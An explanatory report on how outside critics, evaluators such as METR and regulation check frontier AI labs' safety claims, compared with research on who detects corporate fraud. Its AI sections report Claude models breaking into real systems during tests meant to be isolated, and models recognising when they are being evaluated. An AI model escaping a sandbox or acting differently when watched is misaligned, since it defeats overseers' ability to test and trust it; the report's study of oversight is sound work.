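# How Outside Critics Hold Frontier AI Labs Accountable, and What Research on Corporate Fraud Detection Teaches

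## Who checks the claims of AI labs, and why compare them with fraud detectors?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of such models, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it puts stricter duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The labs know far more about their models than anyone else does, and much of what the public hears about the dangers comes from them. Outside critics try to check what the labs say. The term covers anyone who does not work for a lab and who publicly examines its claims or conduct, with or without its cooperation.

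### What the labs tell the public

A lab publishes a system card with a new model to describe its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) as "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents. A safety framework is more like a standing policy, in which the lab states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, and Kodama and Chen note that its commitments are then legally binding. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it argues at length that the danger from its current models is low.

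Incident reports describe what went wrong. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies sometimes publish their own accounts too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

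Executives and companies also make claims in interviews, posts and announcements, which follow no set format and often come without the underlying data. Anthropic backed a claim that its Mythos model had made its staff four times more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had to begin by asking what the figure meant. On one straightforward reading, the company gained as much from its AI as it would if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, which the piece considered very unlikely.

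### One claim, and how far a reader could check it

How much AI speeds up AI research matters for safety because models that do most of the research on their own successors might improve faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with the pace before AI began to help, as an early warning threshold. In its partly redacted *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

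A reader with only the public report could check a fair amount. In it, Anthropic stated the threshold, noted that it had updated the threshold since the previous report, and admitted that it was less confident than before that it remained under it. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported the admission. A reader could also plot the scores of released models over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an issue of his newsletter, conceded that the public models alone support a reassuring interpretation, with one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but wrote that nobody can maintain this interpretation once the internal models are included.

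But a reader in August could not add them. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one and did not plan to release it. Nor could a reader tell how close "not yet" was to "yes". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, could see more. Anthropic gave it the private version of the report, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week examination of internal data with interviews of roughly 15 employees.

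*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

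The public sentence was therefore true by Anthropic's own central estimate, but it left out how small the margin was. A misleading disclosure is a public statement that is false or that omits facts a reader needs to judge it. Whether this sentence was one is debatable, since the public report did warn of lower confidence.

METR's access also did not settle how much Anthropic's progress had sped up by October. Lorica notes that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. On much of the question, the public now has METR's word as well as Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but readers still cannot redo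 the work.

Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for much tougher scrutiny of the labs but accepts that many of these details should stay confidential. It concludes that publishing more cannot close the gap by itself and that somebody independent has to examine the labs from the inside.

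### Who does the checking

Few checkers have access to a lab's internal information. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Journalists often work this way too, even if their best stories come from sources. For example, the finding in the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* came from one of the company's own reports, which few people outside the field would have read to the end.

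Newsletter writers and bloggers do read documents to the end, and can give them more space than a newspaper would. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the system card part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He tentatively accepted the "low" rating for misalignment but rejected the company's decision on the threshold for automated research. A day later, a forum user, cheema (2026), focused more narrowly on what the card disclosed about the model's ability to recognise a test, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit, Anthropic had found internal signs of such recognition that it linked to a choice the model made, up from 36% for an earlier model. The card gave little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so a reader cannot tell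 how much to discount the good test results.

Watchdog groups are nonprofits that track companies' promises and publicise breaches. Academics test released models and work on testing methods. Users find things by accident. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) points out that users discovered many capabilities of past models only after release, by wording requests differently or connecting a model to other software. Rival firms have the expertise and the commercial incentive to find faults in a competitor's claims, although a lab that demands openness from others invites the same demand.

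Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test a lab's models or review its practices, usually by agreement with the lab. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release without pay, using the same interface as customers and some extra information from Anthropic. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. Governments also test models, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

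Employees see the most of what happens inside a lab, and a good deal of what outside critics know starts with them. An insider who reports wrongdoing or danger is called a whistleblower, though writers on finance sometimes use the word for whoever first exposes a fraud, inside the company or not.

### Detecting, verifying, enforcing

People who call for accountability often conflate three jobs that need different skills and powers. Detection means uncovering a hidden failure or false statement. Verification means establishing whether a known claim is true. Enforcement means penalizing someone for a false statement or a breach.

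When Anderljung and colleagues list the purposes of outside scrutiny, they separate verifying a developer's claims from searching for flaws. A developer may misrepresent what it knows, which gives outsiders a claim to verify. But it may also not know about a flaw, or prefer not to look for it, and then someone has to search for the flaw because there is no claim to verify.

A claim can be true but badly supported, so checking only whether it is true can miss problems with the evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put the risk of a catastrophe through automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, or by any weaker Anthropic model, at "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The argument relied on a survey of how people used the model. The reviewers objected to the survey's small sample, coarse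 questions and framing, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

Insiders and outsiders can both contribute to detection. Anthropic's first search for the break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three, but it missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic says it found that batch, which contained a fourth break-in, in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth break-in itself, but it might have overlooked it for longer if it had not been preparing files for an outsider.

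Critics can detect and verify problems, but they cannot fine anyone. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue to impose it. To have an effect, a critic's finding has to reach someone with that kind of power or embarrass the lab into changing.

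### Why corporate fraud is a useful comparison

Investors have the same problem with companies in general. Managers know the true state of the business, shareholders rely on the accounts, and good news raises the share price whether or not it is accurate. Enough companies have been caught committing fraud that researchers can count who exposed them, but nobody has a comparable sample of AI labs. The best-known count comes from a study of large American companies by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales.

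AI labs benefit from looking both capable and safe, so they have a reason to talk up the speed of their research to investors and to play it down in risk reports. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, observed that one batch of Anthropic's figures, including an eightfold rise in the code its typical engineer merged each quarter, was unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but critics have to allow for the incentive. Redwood's writer suspected that one number was too high, while METR thought a different measure of the same trend might be higher than the public wording implied.

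Anderljung and colleagues cite warnings from other industries. Tobacco companies held data on the harm their products did and hid it for about fifty years. At Enron, the American energy company, auditors failed to uncover and report a continuing fraud. They had access to the books, but they were not independent of the management and had reasons not to criticise it.

None of this presumes that AI labs commit fraud. In the ordinary legal sense, fraud is a false statement about something important that others rely on and are harmed by. The person making it must know it is false or not care whether it is true, and must intend others to rely on it. American securities law also covers half-truths, which mislead by leaving out a fact, but it too requires a guilty state of mind, which an honest error lacks. The miscounted survey answer in the February report appears to be an error, and METR alleges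 nothing worse in its review.

A lab that pledges to run a test and later skips it has broken a promise, but it committed fraud only if it never meant to keep the promise when it made it. Under SB 53 the breach may still be an offence, since the law punishes failure to follow a published framework regardless of intent. A lab may also openly rewrite a promise, as Anthropic did with its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. This change is neither fraud nor breach, but a critic may still think the new threshold too lax, and has to compare two versions of the document to notice the change.

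### What a checker needs

Doing this work well depends largely on incentives, access and legal protection. Finance offers incentives that AI mostly lacks. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and profits if the price falls, so short sellers can make money by finding bad news. Under a US rule called qui tam, a private person who exposes fraud against the government receives a share of the money recovered. By contrast, the forum user who criticized the Mythos 5.2 system card in detail could expect little more than a few readers.

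Reviewers usually get access from the company they are examining, and Anderljung and colleagues observe that whoever controls access has a veto in practice. Sometimes the veto is explicit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block their review or redact any part of it, though it did neither.

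Legal protection matters to employees who speak out and to outsiders who investigate. The usual proposal for researchers is a safe harbor, a promise by law or contract not to punish work done in good faith under stated conditions. Anderljung and colleagues want one because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes will keep to a checklist, which finds only problems that somebody has already thought of.

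## Who actually detects corporate fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) counted who exposed frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed as many as auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) combined. Congress had no such count when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. Lawmakers assumed that the institutions charged with catching fraud had failed and needed strengthening, so the law put new duties on auditors and gave a bigger budget to the SEC, which regulates the American stock market.

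### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 cases

Nobody keeps a register of frauds, so Dyck and colleagues started from shareholder lawsuits. When a company's share price drops on bad news, American law firms almost automatically file a class action (a suit on behalf of all the affected shareholders). A large fraud that comes to light will therefore probably lead to a suit. A Stanford database listed 2,171 such suits for the period, but because law firms file so readily, many were baseless, and Dyck and colleagues spent most of their effort removing those.

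The researchers first kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which are rich enough to be worth suing. That left 501 suits. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits about the conduct of outsiders such as share underwriters and mutual funds, and suits that settled for less than $3 million, the threshold earlier legal research uses to separate nuisance claims from serious ones. Of the remaining 230 cases, they removed 14 in which managers had made an optimistic forecast and could not have known it would fail, which left a final sample of 216. Articles that cite the 2007 draft, which NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007) summarised, use the older sample of 230 and report somewhat different shares.

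These are alleged frauds. The insurance that covers directors and officers does not pay out if a court finds fraud, so the companies settled before any verdict, almost always without admitting wrongdoing. Some cases may have been gross negligence or error. Dyck and colleagues accept this because they want to know how serious failures come to light, whether or not they were intentional. Including such cases also makes their count more useful for AI labs, where most of the disputed conduct is not legally fraud.

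### Who was first

For each case, the team read about 800 news articles, dating from three months before the alleged misconduct began, to identify who started the exposure. It is often someone other than the person the press remembers. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. Sherron Watkins, the employee known as the Enron whistleblower, added inside information when the scandal was already becoming public.

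Because such decisions take judgment, a law student and at least one of the economists coded each case independently. A year later, the economists coded every case again without looking at the first results. They also circulated a 70-page file of the key articles and asked colleagues for corrections. As a further check, they looked at share prices around the date of each supposed revelation. Prices fell by an average of about 20% over two days, after adjusting for market movements, so the information was evidently new to investors.

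The team credited the media with detecting a fraud only when an article gave no other source. This method could still miss tips from employees, because reporters can leave them out of their articles. The count for employees is therefore more likely too low than too high.

Short sellers have reasons to hide their role, since an investor known for exposing companies may lose access to information and be sued or investigated for spreading false rumours. The researchers therefore inferred short sellers' involvement from short interest, the number of shares that investors have sold short and not yet bought back. They reassigned a case to a short seller if the company's average short interest in the three months before the revelation was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year. This raised the number of short-seller cases from 5 to 22. The researchers had originally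 classified ten of the 17 added cases as disclosures by the company itself.

A surge in short selling shows that somebody expected bad news, but not that the same person revealed it. Short sellers account for 11 (about 10%) of the 112 cases in which Dyck and colleagues were most confident about who detected the fraud. Studies devoted to short sellers examine their role more closely.

The company's management or board disclosed 64 of the 216 frauds, usually after a change of managers or in a financial crisis. The study excludes these 64 because they would understate the role of boards, which presumably stop many frauds that never become public. It classes everyone else as external, including ordinary employees. The table gives the 152 external cases, and its last column shows the original count before the short-seller rule.

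| Detector | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size | Cases before short-seller rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% | 26 |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% | 5 |
| Stock analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% | 24 |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% | 22 |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% | 20 |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% | 16 |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 10 |
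| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% | 9 |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% | 5 |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 5 |

The researchers weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed it. They capped the largest amounts because Cendant's $9.7 billion alone would otherwise have dominated a sample with a median of $34 million.

Before this count, academics had three main theories of who ought to catch fraud. Lawyers pointed to auditors and the SEC, whose job it is, and who found 17% of the external cases. Others expected plaintiffs' law firms to do it for the fees, but these firms were first in only 3%. Finance scholars looked to people with money at risk and those who work for them. Shareholders, analysts and auditors together found 28%, and banks found none. Employees, journalists and industry regulators, who have little place in any of these theories, found 43%.

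Dyck and colleagues explain this by how much effort it takes to get information. An engineer at Northeast Utilities came across management's misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. A regulator that inspects a drug company's products may stumble on something the company should have told its investors. Both learn of the problem through their ordinary work, whereas an SEC official or a short seller has to go looking for it.

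The media's share of detections almost doubles when cases are weighted by size, probably because journalists gain more from a scoop about a famous company. Ten of the 20 media cases came from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. Four came from small trade publications, including *Inside Radio* and the *Cancer Letter*, which are more like the newsletters that cover AI.

The shares are not success rates. A large company has thousands of employees, and the researchers think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several of them knowing. Yet employees were the first to expose the fraud in only 26 of the 152 cases. If the researchers are right, employees at most of the other companies knew about the fraud and either said nothing or said nothing that reached the public first.

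### Money, careers and access

To see what successful detectors had in common, the team fitted a conditional logit, a model that estimates how a trait changes the odds that one candidate in a group is the one who succeeds. For each fraud the candidates were ten kinds of detector, and each kind could have up to three traits:

- **Money to gain:** short sellers have it, and so do employees in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and qui tam rewards are therefore possible.
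- **A career to advance:** this applies to analysts, auditors, regulators, the SEC, law firms and journalists.
- **No inside access:** this applies to everyone except employees and auditors, the two groups who mostly got their information from inside the company.

The study estimates that financial incentives raised the probability of being the one to detect a fraud by about 23 percentage points and career concerns raised it by 11.5, while a lack of inside access lowered it by about 15. Weighting the cases by size made the access effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study concludes that the effort of investigating from outside deters people from pursuing ordinary frauds but not very large ones.

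The model is less reliable than its 1,520 observations suggest. There are only ten kinds of detector, and the traits hardly vary within each kind, so the results largely restate the table. The effects in percentage points also depend on a candidate's starting chance of being the detector. The published figures are about a quarter of the model's raw coefficients, which is what a logit model gives when that chance is even. If ten candidates were equally likely, each would start at one in ten. The same coefficients would then imply much smaller effects in the same order: money would add about 12 points and career concerns about 5, while a lack of access would take away about 4.

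### What detectors gained and lost

Dyck and colleagues also traced what happened afterwards to those who detected fraud. People who speak up have presumably judged that it is worthwhile, so their outcomes should be better than a typical employee or auditor could expect from doing the same.

Even so, eight of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards. When another outsider exposed the fraud, about 15% of auditors lost the client, and among large companies in general the yearly figure was 5%. The study found no significant evidence that auditors who exposed fraud won other clients in return. Until Sarbanes-Oxley, managers chose the auditors who checked them. Independent evaluators of AI models have a similar problem, since a lab can decline to invite them back.

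The 20 analysts who exposed a fraud tended to be prominent already. Half were on *Institutional Investor* magazine's list of top analysts, compared with a tenth of the other analysts covering the same companies. They were no more likely than the others to be promoted later. One regression suggests that they were less likely to drop off the list within two years, but it has only 34 observations, and a simple comparison shows no significant difference.

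Journalists benefited slightly. The team compared 17 of them with 154 colleagues in similar posts at the same publications. After a year, 18% of the 17 had moved to a better job and none to a worse one, compared with 10% and 12% of their peers. By the third year, promotion rates were almost the same, at 24% for the 17 and 22% for their peers, but only 6% of the 17 had been demoted, compared with 26% of their peers. The sample was small, and an outside expert had to judge what counted as a better job.

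Employees took the largest risks. In ten of the study's 27 employee cases (one more than in its main count), the whistleblower stayed anonymous. In 14 of the 17 cases with a named employee (82%), the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change a great deal. George Galatis, the engineer at Northeast Utilities, said of his decision to speak out, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't." The lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, predicted that his client would never work in corporate America again.

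The employees who exposed fraud had mixed motives, and in about a third of the cases they seem to have acted partly to avoid legal liability. Weston Smith, a vice president at the hospital company HealthSouth, himself received a 27-month sentence. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, offered his information to a short seller, a plaintiffs' lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and got little more than a small consulting contract. Several others had sued their employer for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired them for raising the matter internally or they had spoken out in revenge for being fired.

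### The healthcare comparison

A few employees received large rewards for reporting fraud. Under the qui tam rule, a whistleblower can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, and three settled cases in the sample brought rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The study lists Donald McLendon for both of the $35 million rewards. The money took five to ten years to arrive. Jim Alderson, who received the $70 million in a case against the hospital company Quorum, had lost his job and lived in five towns over the following ten years.

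Healthcare, where such rewards are possible, offers a test of whether they bring more people forward. Employees were the first to expose the fraud in 7 of the 17 externally detected healthcare cases (41%), compared with 19 of 135 in all other industries (14%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap persisted after controlling for how heavily the industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had, since employees in flatter organisations may see more of what executives do.

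Still, 17 cases is a very small sample. If someone else had detected three of the seven, the healthcare share would have been 24%. Healthcare may also differ from other industries in ways that nobody measured, such as the professional ethics of doctors and nurses. Later studies of reward programmes use larger samples.

The usual objection to rewards is that they invite false accusations. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of shareholder suits ended in dismissal or a trivial settlement in healthcare (37%) than elsewhere (58%). The counts printed beside the healthcare figure imply 43%, which is still lower. But a person chasing a reward would file a qui tam claim rather than a shareholder suit, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about false qui tam claims. The researchers proposed extending qui tam rewards to corporate fraud generally, based on these results.

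### After Sarbanes-Oxley

Auditors were the first to detect the fraud in 7 of the 114 external cases that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in July 2002, and in 9 of the 38 that ended after it. This rise from 6% to 24% is the clearest change in the data. The law moved the power to hire and fire auditors from management to independent directors and barred audit firms from selling consulting work to the companies they audited. The SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%, but that is based on only six cases before the law and four after.

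It is hard to say which change mattered because they came so close together. Within about two years, auditors also received a new professional standard on fraud and saw one of the largest firms in their industry collapse. They may have become more alert because they were frightened, in which case the improvement could have faded after 2004, when the sample ends.

Sarbanes-Oxley also tried to help employees report fraud, by giving them confidential channels for complaints and protection from dismissal. After the law, employees' share of detections fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection worked. They suggest that it helps little if colleagues shun the whistleblower, or if the employer goes bankrupt when the fraud comes out. The evidence is inconclusive, since two more employee cases after the law would have erased the fall.

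### The frauds nobody finds

The figures so far cover only frauds that somebody found and made public. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their sample omits both frauds that nobody catches and those that a company stops before outsiders hear of them. This selection bias affects nearly all research on misconduct. If a certain kind of fraud usually stays hidden, the people best placed to notice it will look unimportant in any count of detections.

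*Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* reports that the databases researchers commonly use omit 17% to 80% of the events they are supposed to contain, and that 46% to 98% of the events they do include are unrelated to charges of financial fraud. These unrelated events are why Dyck and colleagues had to discard so many lawsuits, and why studies with looser filters can reach different results.

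*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron and roughly a fifth of all large listed companies in the United States. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors at a time when journalists, investors and short sellers all suspected that one of those clients might be the next Enron.

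The method needs two assumptions. Before the collapse, fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as among other companies. After it, the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients. If both hold, the former clients show how much fraud there really was, and the other companies show how much of it comes out under normal scrutiny. In general,

share of companies caught = share committing fraud × share of frauds detected.

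The first assumption makes the share committing fraud the same in both groups, so it cancels when one divides one group's equation by the other's. The second sets the detection rate for former Andersen clients at 1. What remains is

normal detection rate = share caught among other companies ÷ share caught among former Andersen clients.

The researchers counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came out between then and the end of 2003, so companies could not have behaved better in anticipation of the scrutiny. The sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies.

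One measure counts restatements, which are corrections a company makes to accounts it has already published. The study excludes clerical errors. Of the 168 restatements, the published ratio implies that 51 were at former Andersen clients and 117 at other companies. That is 14.4% of the 353 former Andersen clients and 4.9% of the 2,404 others, and dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 0.34. For securities frauds that auditors helped to expose, the figures imply 7 cases among former Andersen clients and 14 among the others, or 2.0% against 0.6%, which gives a detection rate of 0.29. The study's best estimate pools the two measures and puts the detection rate at 0.33, or about one fraud in three, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

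In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that somebody later exposed. Dividing this by the detection rate, 0.332, gives an estimate that 10.2% of large companies were committing securities fraud, whether or not anyone exposed it. The confidence interval runs from 7% to 14%.

In that calculation, the 3.39% comes from shareholder suits about any kind of misleading disclosure, while the 0.332 detection rate comes from accounting problems. For shareholder suits, the Andersen comparison gave a detection rate of 0.47, which would put the share of companies committing fraud at 7.2%. Dyck and colleagues consider 0.47 too high because a new auditor has little chance of discovering, for instance, that a client has been fixing prices with a competitor, so some frauds at former Andersen clients must have stayed hidden even after the collapse.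 The argument is reasonable, but the 10% depends on applying a detection rate for accounting problems to a much wider category.

The researchers describe their estimate of fraud as a lower bound. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is below one third and there is more fraud than they estimate. The lower bound holds only if the first assumption does. If Andersen's clients had instead committed fraud 1.5 times as often as other companies, the detection rate would be about one half, and the share of companies committing fraud would fall to about 7%.

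There is decent evidence against that possibility. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct for 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other auditors' clients. The team also repeated the exercise for 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had passed, and found no significant difference between the two groups. However, the estimate from auditor-detected fraud is fragile because it relies on 21 cases. Leaving out communication and transport companies raises it from 0.29 to 0.59. The restatement estimate barely changes, so it is more dependable, although a restatement need not involve dishonesty.

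The estimate has also changed since a 2014 draft of the study, in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales put the detection rate at one quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven. Most of the other methods reviewed in the published version, including a survey of chief financial officers and models for detecting suspicious accounts, suggest that between 10% and 18% of companies misbehave. Readers can be fairly confident that much fraud stays hidden, but less confident that the hidden share is exactly two thirds.

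If a detection rate of one third roughly applies to the earlier study, it would have missed about 430 frauds in addition to its 216 cases, and nobody knows who could have exposed them. A list of known failures at AI labs also omits the undetected ones, but no one can yet estimate how many. The fraud estimate relied on the collapse of Andersen, when outsiders suddenly examined one group of companies much harder than another, and AI labs have had no equivalent event.

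### What fraud examiners report

A very different source, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), provides a partial check on who detects fraud. This professional body for investigators surveys its members every two years. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them.

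Tips first brought 43% of the frauds to light, far more than any other method. Internal audit detected 15%, management review 13%, and external auditors no more than 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and so exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Customers supplied another 21% and vendors 11%. Tips have been the most common detection method in every edition since 1996.

Like the lawsuit study, the survey found that people who come across a problem in their daily work detect more fraud than the external auditors whom the company pays to examine its books. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because the survey covers fraud that people commit against their own employer. Nine in ten cases involved somebody stealing or misusing the organisation's property, and only 6% involved false financial statements. Management wants to hear about theft by a clerk because it is the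 victim, so an employee who reports such a theft can expect a better reception than one who reports that management itself is misleading the public.

The survey has selection problems too. It includes only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud, and 59% of the respondents work in-house for a single employer. Organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 and caught the fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. ACFE presents this as a sign that hotlines work, but organisations that set one up are probably better run in other ways.

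The survey includes some frauds that a study like that of Dyck and colleagues would miss. Respondents said 46% of the cases never went to the police. Of the organisations that did not report a case to the police, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as one reason. In 1% of cases, respondents said the media had learned of the fraud after its discovery.

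## Are short sellers and journalists reliable detectors?

Short sellers and journalists were the first to expose 42 of the 152 externally detected frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues. They lack the access that auditors and employees have, which makes them the closest equivalent in finance to an outside critic of an AI lab. But a list of frauds includes only the accusations that were true. Judging how reliable these detectors are also requires knowing how often they accuse honest companies, and how long they take to convince anyone when they are right.

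### How an activist short seller makes money

Most short sellers don't explain their trades, but activist short sellers publish their reasons. They usually start their research with company accounts, court files and subsidiaries' registry filings, then talk to former employees and customers and visit the company's sites. They typically build up their bet against the company before releasing the report, as Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* describes.

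Suppose a share trades at $50. A short seller borrows 100,000 shares, sells them for $5 million and publishes a report criticizing the company. If the price drops to $40, the seller buys the shares back for $4 million, returns them to the lender and keeps $1 million, minus fees. If the price climbs to $70, the seller loses $2 million. The possible loss is unlimited because a share price has no ceiling, and a short seller who is right about a company can still run out of money before it collapses.

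A short seller who publishes a report profits if the share price falls, whether or not the report is true. A seller who holds the bet for a year needs investors to still believe the allegations after a year of argument, but one who buys the shares back within the hour can profit from a false report before anybody has checked it.

Reputation is supposed to prevent that, because investors stop listening to someone who keeps getting it wrong. This works best for well-known short sellers. *Short Activism* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, contrasts fund managers such as David Einhorn and Bill Ackman, who are famous enough to move prices, with a newer group who post anonymously on sites such as Seeking Alpha, which publishes investors' articles. Activist Insight, a data company, reported at the time that most activist short sellers were anonymous.

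### Do short sellers notice fraud early?

Short sellers as a group are good at picking stocks that will do badly. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2008), in *Which Shorts Are Informed?*, studied trading on the New York Stock Exchange from 2000 to 2004, when short sales made up more than 12.9% of the volume. Over the next 20 trading days, heavily shorted stocks did worse than lightly shorted ones by an average of 1.16%, after adjusting for risk. When institutions did the shorting, the gap was 1.43%. But a stock can do badly for many reasons, most of which don't involve fraud.

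Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied short selling in companies that had misrepresented their accounts. Short interest rose steadily above its expected level over the 19 months before the public found out, and rose most where the misconduct was severe. Misconduct also came to light faster at companies with more short selling, and their share prices were less inflated in the meantime.

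Short sellers may not cause the faster discovery, because a clumsy fraud might both attract them and be easy for everyone else to find.

The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, since it starts from known misconduct. An investor looking at a heavily shorted company needs to know how likely it is to be fraudulent. Suppose one company in ten is committing fraud, roughly what Dyck and colleagues estimated for large American companies. Suppose also that short sellers target 40% of the fraudulent companies and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 companies, they would target 40 frauds and 90 honest businesses, so fewer than a third of their targets would be frauds. The 40% and 10% are invented, but they show how skilled short sellers can still be wrong about most of their targets. For the same reason, a critic's past successes are little help in judging the next accusation unless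 somebody has also counted the critic's false accusations.

### The disputed SEC experiment

If short sellers catch fraud, making their work easier should make managers more careful. Researchers could test this because, from 2005 to 2007, the SEC lifted price tests for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. Price tests were rules that restricted short selling while a share's price was falling. The SEC chose the companies arbitrarily, so they should have been like the others except for the rule.

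*Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) compared companies exempt from the price tests, which restricted short selling, with companies still subject to them. Its measures included discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will eventually pay. They also included how often a company narrowly beat its earnings target, which can be a sign that someone manipulated the numbers. Both measures fell at the exempt companies during the experiment and rose again when it ended. The exempt companies were also more likely to be caught for frauds they had begun before the experiment. This evidence suggests that short selling both deterred managers from manipulating earnings and helped expose fraud.

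Black, Desai, Litvak, Yoo and Yu (2019), in *The Reg SHO Reanalysis Project*, reexamined the work of Fang and colleagues and found no support for its main finding on earnings. Fang and colleagues wrote a reply defending their work. In *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, Black's team then looked at whether the rule change could have influenced managers by increasing short selling, lowering share prices or frightening executives, and found no evidence of any of these. When the team reran four prominent studies of the experiment with a common sample and method, the reported effects disappeared.

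Another problem is that many teams of researchers have reused the SEC's experiment, each testing a different outcome on the same companies. At the usual threshold for significance, about one test in 20 will seem to find an effect where none exists. After correcting for this, Heath, Ringgenberg, Samadi and Werner (2023) concluded in *Reusing Natural Experiments* that many published results from the experiment may be false positives.

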